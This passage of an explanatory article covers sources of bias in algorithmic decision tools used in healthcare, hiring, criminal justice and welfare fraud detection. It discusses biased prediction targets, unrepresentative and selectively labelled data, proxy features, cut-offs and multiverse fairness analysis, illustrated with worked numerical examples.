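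Several of the same researchers went on to check tools for dozens of healthcare providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), their guide for such organisations, reports that they found biased tools throughout the US healthcare system, and that a wrong target was a far more common cause than unrepresentative training data. The guide advises organisations to list every algorithm they use, and to record what each one should ideally predict and what it actually predicts. If the two differ, the organisation should compare the scores with something closer to the ideal, then retrain the tool or stop using it. One senior person should keep the list up to date.

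Writing down the ideal target is hard to automate. By 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models linked to their patient records, and about three-quarters of those hospitals evaluated at least some of the models for bias. Impact Pro would have passed an evaluation that only compared its predictions with the recorded target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a statistical method, AEquity, that can help choose the least biased of several targets using data from as few as 1,024 patients, but someone must first think of the alternative targets and record them.

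### Arrests, removals and mistaken claims

Using arrest to measure offending causes a problem similar to using cost to measure illness, but the affected group, which police watch more closely, gets scores that are too high instead of too low. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A but only 30% of those in group B. The arrest rates are 20% and 12%, so an accurate model of arrest will rate group A as riskier. A predicted arrest risk of 15% corresponds to a 30% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

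Researchers cannot measure this distortion directly because nobody observes all offending. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends asking how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In the Broward County data, Black and white defendants could have reoffended at the same rate if police caught Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white ones, assuming that everyone rearrested had reoffended.

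Child protection has a similar problem. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a screening tool to assess a child's underlying risk of maltreatment before officials step in. Maltreatment often happens out of sight, so the available targets are events that agencies record, such as another referral, a hospital stay or the child's removal to foster care. But officials decide which children to remove. If they remove children from poor families more readily than equally endangered children from richer ones, a model trained on removals will give poor families higher scores and will appear accurate when checked against later removals. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) notes the suspicion that such tools simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

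Coston also describes a target that was too broad. The UK Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. The department's model instead predicted whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, so it treated honest mistakes as fraud. Later investigations found that the model made more errors for some groups than for others, with differences by age and disability, among other characteristics.

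### Drawing the causes

Guerdan and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out what can go wrong with a target. Their diagram connects the features, the information only the human decision-maker has, the decision, the construct and the recorded target. They call a systematic difference between the target and the construct "outcome measurement error". It can arise in any tool, and using cost as a measure of need is one example.

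Four more faults can arise when the decision affects the outcome. The first is called an intervention effect. If social workers help a family and the child comes to no harm, a model that doesn't account for the help will learn that similar families are low-risk. It will then underestimate risk for the people who would benefit most from help. The second fault is that nobody records outcomes for people whom an earlier decision excluded. The third is that earlier decisions leave some groups over- or under-represented in the data. The fourth is that unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the outcome.

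Guerdan and colleagues divide building a tool into two steps. In the measurement step, the developer assumes some relationship between the construct and the records, often without writing it down. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict the resulting target. Testing the model on fresh cases checks only the second step, because the construct is missing from those cases too. One way to examine the first step is to train a model on one target and test it on several others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Another is the Oracle Test, in which the developer imagines a model that predicts the target perfectly and asks what concerns remain. For example, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have placed some Black patients behind healthier white ones.

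Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn the same idea into a definition. Let S be the best possible prediction of the target from the features and the person's group. The target is biased if, for some score s,

average N given S = s, group A ≠ average N given S = s, group B

In the worked example, these averages are 8.4 and 12 at a score of 8,400. On a diagram of causes, an arrow runs from need to cost. A second path from group to cost that bypasses need, such as poorer access to care, is a warning sign. If group membership affected cost only by making people sicker or healthier, cost would be an unbiased target.

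Mhasawade and colleagues also asked what an auditor can learn from a second, unbiased proxy that is an effect of the construct. If people with the same score differ by group on that proxy, they must differ on the construct too. But if they don't differ on the proxy, the auditor can't conclude without further assumptions that they don't differ on the construct, because a noisy proxy can hide a real difference. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap than the cleaner one. An auditor with an imperfect measure of need can therefore be more confident when finding bias than when ruling it out.

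They then returned to the hospital case, using artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues had modeled on the real ones and released. A model that predicted costs without using race was slightly miscalibrated, because white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. Adding race as an input removed this gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The same thing happens in the worked example when the model learns who belongs to which group.

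All of this requires at least one unbiased proxy, and Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to find a biased target without one. They treat the number of chronic conditions as unbiased. That is questionable because a condition usually enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the hospital study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9), so some of their illnesses may have gone unrecorded. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded gap of 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8.

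Coston's test doesn't need an unbiased proxy, but it does need someone to name a quantity the score should not predict. After recalibrating the score for each outcome, the test compares how well it predicts acceptable outcomes, such as a student's later grades, with how well it predicts the forbidden quantity, such as race. The tool passes if its errors are clearly smaller for every acceptable outcome than for the forbidden quantity. In Coston's admissions example, the tool passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. A faulty tool can also pass if the wrong quantity is named. In the hospital study, the average score was at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients, so the score carried little information about race and would probably have passed a test with race as the forbidden quantity. To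 catch the fault, someone would have had to suspect the problem already and name cost instead.

### Keeping the biased target and changing the inputs

In hiring and admissions there may be no better target to switch to, because the only record of an applicant's quality is someone's past judgement. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) keep the biased judgements as the target but restrict the model's inputs. They used 1,112 applications to a public policy master's programme, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. They treated these scores as the applicants' true quality, then added a known bias by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount, with b between 0 and 2.5.

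Their comparison model read the applications as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but together they reveal a great deal. Given a random man and a random woman, a model using about 1,000 of these numbers could tell which was which 99.6% of the time, even though the researchers had left out the gender field. That allows the bias to pass into the predictions, according to a formula they derived:

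bias of the model = bias before the penalty + 2b × g

Here, bias means the average difference in score between the male and female versions of the same application, and g is how much switching names, pronouns and similar cues changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. With these embeddings, g was 0.91 and the bias before the penalty was −0.64, slightly in women's favour. At b = 2.5, the male version of an application therefore scores on average about 3.9 points higher than the female version. In the experiment, the share of women in the top 20% fell to almost zero at that level.

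The alternative is a *rubric embedding*, in which each number is an application's score on a question an expert considers relevant. With the programme's admissions staff, the researchers drew up 396 items, such as grades in particular courses, length of work in each sector and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model scored each application on these items, and a regression learned to predict the biased scores from the results. Gender was now hard to recover, with the same measure at 61.7% (50% is chance). The regression showed almost no bias at any value of b, and its top 20% included more women and had higher original scores than that of any other method. Deleting gendered words before making ordinary embeddings worked less well, because a model could still identify gender 81.3% of the time.

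The embedding model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the rubric model did, but the rubric model was better at predicting the original scores. In practice a developer has only the biased scores, and would choose the wrong model by picking the one that predicts them more accurately.

The experiment favoured the method in some respects. The researchers built the rubric from the officers' scoring guide and then treated the officers' scores as the truth, so the results show that a rubric can recover the officers' judgement after someone has distorted it, but not that the judgement was sound. The added bias also depended only on gender. Isley and colleagues separately simulated a preference for economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom are men. The rubric model still scored male and female versions alike, but the quality of the selected class fell as the preference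 grew. Degree subject was one of the 396 items, so the model could learn the preference directly.

For the same reason, a rubric would probably not have fixed the hospital software. The software already left out race, and it used diagnoses and past treatment, which a doctor might well list as relevant. Lower spending on equally sick Black patients would still have led the model to underestimate their need, and the remedy that worked was changing the target.

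## Choosing whose records the tool learns from

Even with a well-chosen target, a model learns only about the people in the records the developer gives it. Those records may include hardly anyone from some group, or reflect decisions that treated the group unfairly. They may also describe its members less accurately than they describe other people, or lack outcomes for anyone turned away by an earlier decision.

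### Groups that hardly appear

A fitting procedure reduces the total error over all the records, so a group that supplies 5% of them has little influence on the result. Suppose that 40% of people in group A with a two-year gap in employment do well in a job, compared with 70% in group B, where most people with such a gap took the time off to look after a child. A model that sees the gap but not the reason or the group makes one prediction for everybody:

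predicted rate = (share from A × 40%) + (share from B × 70%)

If group B supplies 5% of the records with a gap, the prediction is 41.5%, which is nearly right for group A but 28.5 points too low for group B. If each group supplies half, the prediction is 55%, which is 15 points too high for group A and 15 points too low for group B. Balancing the records divides the error more evenly but doesn't remove it. Removing it would take a feature that records why people stopped working. If a gap meant the same thing in both groups, having few records from group B would not cause this error.

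A count of who is in the data can give reason to suspect bias but can't confirm it. HireVue, an American company whose software scores recorded job interviews, trained its models on human ratings of about 30,000 interviews. In *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, a study of Australian employers, Sheard (2025) reports that 78% of the applicants in those interviews came from North America and 6% from Australia and New Zealand, and that none were First Nations Australians. Sheard concludes that the risk of discrimination is high in countries that the data represent poorly. That is plausible, but the study includes no comparison of the software's accuracy for Australians and Americans.

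From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the benefit rules, and investigated people near the top of the list. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists obtained the model and its training data. The training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have included about 880, because that age group made up 6.93% of the city's recipients. Yet age was by far the model's most important feature, and younger people got higher risk scores.

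Even a random sample of 52 people gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on a rate near 50%, compared with 3 points for a sample of 880. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) concludes that the model scored young people based on a sample too small to be useful. But the model may not have relied much on those 52 people. Scores fell with age across the whole range, so it could have learned the pattern from older recipients and extended it to the under-27s. In that case it was extrapolating, and a larger sample of under-27s would have shown whether the pattern held for them.

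### Past decisions that were already unfair

The program at St George's copied a panel's preferences because its author wrote rules to match the panel's grades. A model fitted to past decisions also copies the preferences behind them, without anyone writing rules. Sheard cites a recruitment system at Amazon that learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Essay-scoring programs trained on human marks can also pick up the markers' habits.

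Some employers instead use their current staff as examples of good workers. One person told Sheard about giving a call centre's best performers a behavioural test, building a profile of the ideal worker from the results, and interviewing only applicants who matched it. The hiring-software company pymetrics also used its clients' employees as examples of success. Such a profile leaves out people the employer refused to hire in the past, even if they would have been good at the job.

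Biased decisions don't always produce a biased model, though. Suppose recruiters interview 500 of 1,000 applicants from well-known universities, and 200 pass. They interview only 50 of 1,000 applicants from little-known universities, and 25 pass. A model that predicts who gets an interview learns rates of 50% and 5%, and repeats the recruiters' preference. If it instead predicts which interviewed applicants pass, it learns rates of 40% and 50%, and favors applicants from little-known universities.

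This correction works only if the recruiters were inconsistent. If they had turned away all 1,000 applicants from little-known universities, the tool would have no results to learn from. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that a model can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough, and will otherwise preserve the bias or make it worse. In a field experiment on hiring for white-collar jobs, candidates chosen with machine learning were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer. The gains came from the kinds of candidates whom recruiters had judged noisily and with bias. But if the 50 people in the example got their interviews because a colleague had recommended them, and the records omit this, the tool can learn little about the other 950 from their 50% pass rate.

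Old decisions can influence a language model that was never trained on them, if the software shows it similar past cases alongside a new one. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested this on requests that models had to approve or deny under written criteria. Changing the recorded decision in three past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised one DeepSeek model's approval rate for the same new request by 39.1 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Four of the seven models shifted towards the recorded decisions. Claude Opus was less easily influenced. In one version of the test, "approve" labels raised its approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

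### Inputs recorded less accurately for some people

HireVue's software turns an applicant's speech into text before scoring it. The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words in the correct transcript

According to Sheard, HireVue reported an average transcription error rate below 10% for English speakers in the United States, but between 12% and 22% for non-native speakers, depending on their country of origin, with the highest rate for speakers from China. The company put the rate for human transcribers at 5–10% and said that competing software could get as many as 45% of words wrong for the Chinese group. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide*, which draws on the company's 2026 documentation, gives an average below 10% for English. Such an average can include speakers with much higher error rates. If nine speakers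 in ten have an error rate of 8% and the tenth has 22%, the average is 9.4%.

Suppose a model gives one point for each of 20 relevant words in an answer. Each word is equally likely to be mistranscribed, and earns no point if it is. An applicant whose speech is transcribed with an error rate of 8% scores 18.4 on average, and one who gives the same answer but is transcribed with an error rate of 22% averages 15.6. With a cut-off of 17, the software would usually pass the first applicant and reject the second.

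Transcription errors may affect real scoring models less. In *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024) transcribed two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, by hand and with four automatic systems. They then trained and tested scoring models on each kind of transcript. The commercial systems transcribed some groups less accurately in nearly every comparison by race, sex or whether English was the speaker's second language. But this did not meaningfully bias the scores, either by changing the gaps between groups or by making the scores match human ratings less closely for some groups. One likely reason is that a long answer contains many clues, so losing some words doesn't change the score much. The finding is good evidence that a gap in transcription accuracy doesn't necessarily produce an equal gap in scores,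 but it doesn't rule out harm to people whose accents were rare in the samples.

An employer therefore needs to know the error in the final score for each group of speakers, but vendors don't always supply this figure. An outside audit in 2021 advised HireVue to investigate how its system assessed different accents, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The audit also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which the system had trouble scoring, so the system sent a disproportionate number of their interviews to human reviewers. Two of the people Sheard interviewed had asked their vendors about accents and received assurances but no evidence. Information scientist Allison Koenecke says in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) that collecting more speech once will not solve the problem and developers need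 to keep testing across many kinds of speech.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A company never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because an earlier decision selects whose outcomes become known. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives two other examples. A bank learns only whether the people it lends to repay, and a court learns only whether the defendants it releases reoffend before trial.

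Suppose 1,000 people apply, the company hires 400, and 300 of those succeed. The success rate among the people hired is 75%, but the rate among all applicants is:

(300 + number of rejected applicants who would have succeeded) ÷ 1,000

The unknown number is between 0 and 600, so the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. More records of the same kind, even from a million applicants, wouldn't narrow this range if the proportions stayed the same.

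Assumptions can narrow this range. If the recruiters chose at least as well as a lottery would, the rejected applicants would have succeeded no more often than the people hired, which lowers the upper limit to 75%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out stronger assumptions that reduce such a range to a single figure. One is that selected and rejected people with the same recorded features had the same prospects. This fails if a recruiter or judge acted on something not in the records. Another is that every kind of person had some chance of selection. Standard corrections give extra weight to selected people who resemble the rejected ones, so they fail for any kind of applicant the company never hired. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that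 these corrections often fail even when the records include everything relevant. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill some of the gaps, but that is risky if the experts share a prejudice.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that differences between decision-makers can help too, because one may accept a person whom another would reject. Suppose the company assigns applications to recruiters at random, and a more lenient recruiter hires 600 of another 1,000 applicants, of whom 420 succeed. The success rate if all 1,000 were hired must then be between 42% and 82%, depending on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have succeeded. Random assignment makes the two recruiters' applicants alike apart from chance differences, so this narrower range roughly applies to the first recruiter's applicants as well.

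Selective labels can make a group look better or worse than it is. If recruiters demand more of women than of men, the women they hire may do better than other women with the same recorded features, and a model trained on those results will overestimate how well female applicants would do. In fraud detection, if officials investigate members of a group only when they have strong suspicions, the people they investigate will often have broken the rules, and a model trained on those cases will overestimate the risk for everyone else in the group.

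### When a tool learns from its own selections

Once a tool is in use, its decisions determine which outcomes the next version can learn from. Suppose 70% of group B's applicants would succeed, but the company has hired only ten of them and, by bad luck, just four have succeeded. The model estimates their chance of success at 40%, and the tool rejects anyone below 50%. The company therefore hires nobody from group B the following year, so the new records contain nothing to correct the estimate, and the model still predicts 40% after every retraining.

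The opposite mistake, overestimating a group's chance of success, tends to correct itself. If the model had put group B's chance at 90% when it was really 40%, the tool would have hired people from the group, many would have failed, and the next version would have learned from those failures. Retraining is therefore more likely to correct errors that let people in than errors that keep people out. Small groups are also more likely to have poor early results by chance. If the true success rate is 70%, a group of ten has about a 5% chance of four or fewer successes, while a group of 200 would almost never have a success rate of 40% or lower.

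*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a similar toy example in which the model accepts only one kind of person, whatever positive weight it starts with. Everyone it accepts succeeds, so the records appear to confirm that the model works. A company can avoid this problem by hiring a few people below the cut-off, ideally chosen at random, and following their results, though some of them will fail.

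### How people entered Rotterdam's records

Rotterdam's fraud model learned from records of several kinds of investigation. The city investigated some people at random, some after anonymous tips, and some because they belonged to a category it was checking that year, such as men in a particular postcode. It retrained the model every year, adding the results of investigations that the model had prompted. According to Braun and colleagues, about half of the 12,707 people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of people chosen at random.

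That difference would affect the ranking if one group entered the data mainly through tips and another mainly through random checks, but not if it raised everyone's score equally. Braun and colleagues describe this possibility for women and men. As an invented example, suppose random checks show that 21% of people in each group break the rules, while investigators find a breach in 60% of cases that begin with a tip.

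| | Men: cases | Men: breaches | Women: cases | Women: breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 800 | 168 | 200 | 42 |
| Tips | 200 | 120 | 800 | 480 |
| All records | 1,000 | 288 (29%) | 1,000 | 522 (52%) |

A model trained without data on how each case began will learn that women are nearly twice as likely as men to break the rules. Removing sex from the inputs would not fully solve this, because other features can reveal a person's sex.

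Rotterdam did not tell the journalists how particular people had entered the data, so they could not check whether this had happened. They could only test how the model treated different people, by changing some details in copies of the training records and scoring them. The model flagged about 1.25 times as many people when every record was changed to describe a woman as when every record was changed to describe a man. It flagged 2.22 times as many when everyone was listed as struggling with Dutch as when everyone was listed as proficient. Parents were more than twice as likely as other people to be flagged, but parenthood itself explained only a little of this. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the model flagged 9% more people than expected.

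These figures show unequal treatment, but we can't tell whether the scores were wrong without knowing how often each group actually broke the rules, and the city withheld those results. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than choosing people at random. Some of its inputs were also poor. Half the people in the data had the language code "0", which the city could not explain.

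In 2021, the city's independent auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found in *gekleurde technologie* that nobody could trace how officials had settled the ethical questions the model raised. It warned that using low literacy as a proxy could bias the model's results. The city told the journalists that it had changed the selection of variables four times before suspending the model that year.

Changing the variables could not correct for how people came to be in the records. Training the tool only on records from random checks would have avoided that problem. A random sample of 2,000 recipients would include about 420 people who had broken a rule and 139 people under 27, more than twice as many young people as the full training set. But it would mean investigating about 1,580 people who had broken no rules, and in some of Rotterdam's investigations officials searched laundry and counted toothbrushes.

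### Whether it matters who writes the code

Better records help only if developers use them well, and some people blame biased tools on developers' prejudices. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment to compare this explanation with biased training data. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to build models that predicted people's maths performance from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Each engineer applied their model to 20,000 new people, producing 8.2 million predictions in total. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so the researchers knew everyone's true result and avoided the problem of selective labels.

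The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative training data. The other three received the same biased sample, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described in their preregistration of the experiment as skewed against women. One of these three received only the data, one also received a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one received the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy and had the models score pairs of people who differed only in gender.

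Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of representative data arose because engineers who received it worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards. The four-page published summary gives no sizes for the other effects. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less variable rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their models were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

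Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. VentureBeat had to correct its headline and article after misinterpreting the results. What did differ was the pattern of errors. Two men's models were more likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. If two models are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, then:

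error variance of the average = error variance of one model × (1 + r) ÷ 2

Averaging two models cuts the variance by 10% if their correlation is 0.8 and by 30% if it is 0.4. This improves accuracy, but if both models underestimate women by five points, their average does too.

The finding about engineers' backgrounds is weaker for some groups than for others. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or roughly 29 per condition. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, or about five per condition, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

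Most of the participants were students at a machine learning bootcamp who did the task as graded homework. They had an average of 1.2 years' work experience, though 31% had already worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers added 60 freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. The results probably apply to junior developers working alone on a fixed task, but less clearly to experienced teams that review each other's work. The participants also knew that their reward depended on accuracy for a representative population. A company that tests a model on a held-back part of its own skewed records gives its developers much less reason to correct the skew.

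A more basic limit is that the researchers chose the target and supplied the data. In a real project, developers and their managers choose both, and the experiment can't show whether different people would choose differently.

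## Coding the inputs, setting the cut-off and picking the model

After choosing a target and gathering records, a developer has to turn each record into numbers, pick a type of model and decide which scores lead to which recommendation. Simson (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, observes that developers often make these decisions ad hoc or without realizing it.

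### Deleting race or sex

The most familiar precaution is to delete the protected characteristic from the inputs. This often achieves little, because other features act as proxies for it. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who worked equally well, but supervisors rated 60% of the men and only 40% of the women as good. Of these employees, 800 women and 200 men had once worked part-time, which made no difference to the ratings within either sex. The developer deletes sex and keeps part-time work as a feature:

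| | Men | Women | Rated good | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has worked part-time | 200 | 800 | 120 + 320 = 440 | 44% |
| Has never worked part-time | 800 | 200 | 480 + 80 = 560 | 56% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the tool recommends everyone who has never worked part-time, which is 80% of men and 20% of women. Part-time work predicts the ratings only because women are more likely to have done it. Deleting sex from the inputs helped a little, since a model that used it would have recommended every man and no women. But each further proxy for sex, such as a career break, would tend to bring the results closer to that outcome.

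The developer could also delete part-time work without losing anything useful in this example. Years of experience may differ between men and women, but it would be harder to give up because it may also be relevant to the job. In a 2023 paper reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's course reader *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*, Emily Black, Rakshit Naidu and colleagues warn that quick fixes such as deleting sensitive attributes often have little practical effect and can even widen the disparity. They also gave an exercise to 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course, and the students struggled to work out which design choices might have caused a given harm.

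### Blanks, bands and small groups

Most models can't use blank entries, so developers have to fill them with some value. If a hospital tool treats a missing blood test as a normal result, people who rarely see a doctor will look healthy. Filling in the average result makes them look average, which is still wrong if they are sicker than most. Developers can instead add a feature that marks the result as missing, so that the model learns what a blank usually means, but this marker may become a proxy for poor access to care.

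Developers often sort age, income or experience into bands to limit the effect of extreme values, protect privacy or make a model easier to read. With bands of 0–4 and 5–9 years, an applicant with four years' experience counts the same as a beginner. If many women have four years because of parental leave and similar men have five, the one-year difference puts the women in the same band as beginners and the men in the band above. Developers may also merge small ethnic groups into "other" or drop them from the training data, and the model then can't learn patterns specific to those groups.

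### The cut-off

Many programs use a predicted probability of 0.5 as the cut-off unless someone changes it. In practice, the cut-off often depends on how many interviews or places are available, and nobody considers what it does to different groups. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, around an average of 60 in group A and 55 in group B:

| Cut-off | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
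|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 70 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

If a company raises its cut-off from 50 to 70 because its recruiters are busy, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls from just above four-fifths to far below it, even though the model has not changed. Comparing rejection rates instead makes the disparity seem to shrink. At a cut-off of 50, the tool rejects members of group B about twice as often as members of group A (31% against 16%), but at 70 it rejects them only 1.1 times as often (93% against 84%).

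### Trying 61,440 combinations

A developer can find out how much such decisions matter by trying every combination of them. Psychologists introduced this method, called *multiverse analysis*, after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. Part of the concern was how much results depend on the analyst. Simson cites an exercise in which 61 analysts used the same data to test whether players with dark skin were more likely to get a red card. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for these players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93).

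Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to fairness. They used US census survey data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, and trained models to predict who had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Features to delete | none, race, sex, both |
| Racial groups to drop from training | none, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, "some other race" |
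| Rescale numbers | yes, no |
| Age | exact, bands of 10 years, three or four equal-sized groups |
| Income | exact, bands of $10,000, three or four equal-sized groups |
| Coding of ordered categories | one number, or a yes-or-no feature for each |
| Type of model | logistic regression, elastic net, random forest, gradient boosting |
| Balance the training and test sets | not at all, by outcome, by race, by both |
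| Cut-off | 0.5, or count only the lowest 10% or 25% of scores as uninsured |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 combinations. For each one, they calculated the *equalized odds difference*, which is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in the false positive rate and the other in the true positive rate (100% minus the false negative rate). With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest rates. A value of 0 means equal error rates, and 1 is the largest possible gap.

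The fairness gap covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy varied from 42% to 72% and was weakly correlated with the gap (0.19), so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have learned little about its fairness. The method of balancing the training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation in the gap, its interaction with the cut-off another 31.3%, and the cut-off alone 8.1%. Every other decision or combination explained less than 1%. Deleting race or sex was not, by itself, among the ten largest effects.

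The split between training and test data mattered most, which is odd because it should have little effect on how the finished tool treats anyone. A likely reason is that some groups were tiny, with the smallest making up 0.01% of the data. If a test set contains three insured people from a group, one wrong prediction moves that group's true positive rate by 33 percentage points, and a different split puts different people in the test set. Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and got a similar ranking of decisions, but that would also happen if every change to the split reshuffled a handful of people. The range from 0 to 1 therefore probably reflects noisy measurement as well as real differences in treatment.

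The interaction with the cut-off is just as hard to interpret. Counting only the lowest 10% of scores as uninsured produced the least fair models when the split was balanced by outcome alone, and on average the fairest under any other split. Because Simson and colleagues studied a single case, they claim only that these decisions can matter, and they warn against simply adopting the best-scoring combination. Applying their method to a random 1% of the combinations, about 600 models, identified the important decisions almost as well as using the full set, so the method need not take much computing.

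### Twenty-eight scores for one model

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept each model and its predictions fixed and changed only the evaluation. They compared racial groups separately or merged them into white and non-white, kept or excluded small groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as citizens only or residents of Los Angeles. These choices give 28 ways (2 × 2 × 7) to evaluate each model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 in the original evaluation and 0 in the most favourable one.

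Merging groups can hide a disparity even when the groups are large. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of white applicants, 60% of Asian applicants and 30% of Black applicants, with equal numbers of Asian and Black applicants. If the Asian and Black applicants are merged, their combined rate is 45%, and their impact ratio relative to white applicants is 0.9. If the three groups are kept separate, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.5 relative to Asian applicants, the group with the highest rate.

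A company could run all 28 evaluations and publish only the best result. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking, by analogy with researchers who try many analyses until one is statistically significant. A reader who sees one good score can't tell how many others the company left out. Simson and colleagues propose publishing the whole range of results, which takes little extra work because the model doesn't need retraining. Someone must still decide which evaluations are reasonable, and a company could pad the list with favourable ones.

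Simson's later work tries to limit the choices themselves. In one study, laypeople chose among the options. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models and were particularly good at keeping small groups from being left out. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) assembles 44 datasets with standard processing steps, so that researchers who depart from those steps have to do so openly. No list of decisions can be complete, though, and each added yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations.

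Teams can evaluate a model poorly without meaning to. For *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola interviewed 25 professionals who worked on four AI projects at one software company headquartered in Brazil. Participants described teams that relied on overall accuracy, and one pointed out that a model with 90% accuracy can get an entire class wrong. This can happen, for example, when the class makes up 10% of the cases. Others said that testing was informal and that teams postponed or skipped fairness checks because the company had no policy requiring them. One said that people "haven't defined a testing approach yet because it's still a new field".

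The interviews took place in June and July 2024 and covered projects including a sign-language translator and a robot that applies lipstick, so they are weak evidence about how developers of hiring or benefits tools work today. They also can't show how common these habits are. But they suggest that an unrepresentative score may come from a team that never considered another way to test.

### Equally accurate models with different effects

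Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would succeed in a job. One model wrongly recommends 20 men and wrongly rejects 20 women, so it recommends 70 men and 30 women. Another wrongly recommends 10 men and 10 women and wrongly rejects 10 of each, so it recommends 50 men and 50 women. Both are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, but the impact ratio is 0.43 for the first and 1 for the second.

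If the groups have different base rates, a perfectly accurate model must recommend them at different rates, and a company may argue that its gap is the price of accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that this argument fails unless the model is already very accurate. They measure a model's usefulness as:

usefulness = true positive rate − λ × false positive rate

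Here, λ is the weight the company gives to false positives. Suppose λ = 1 and there are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the earlier example of a calibrated score. A perfect model recommends 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. Closing this gap with the smallest loss of usefulness means recommending another 300 people from group B, all of them false positives. The false positive rate becomes 300 ÷ 1,300, or 23%, and the usefulness falls from 1 to 0.77. So for any model with a usefulness of 0.77 or less, some set of decisions would be at least as useful and have no gap. The calibrated score has a usefulness of 0.55. But making those decisions requires knowing everyone's outcome in advance, so the proof doesn't give the company a better model.

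### Whether developers must search for the fairest one

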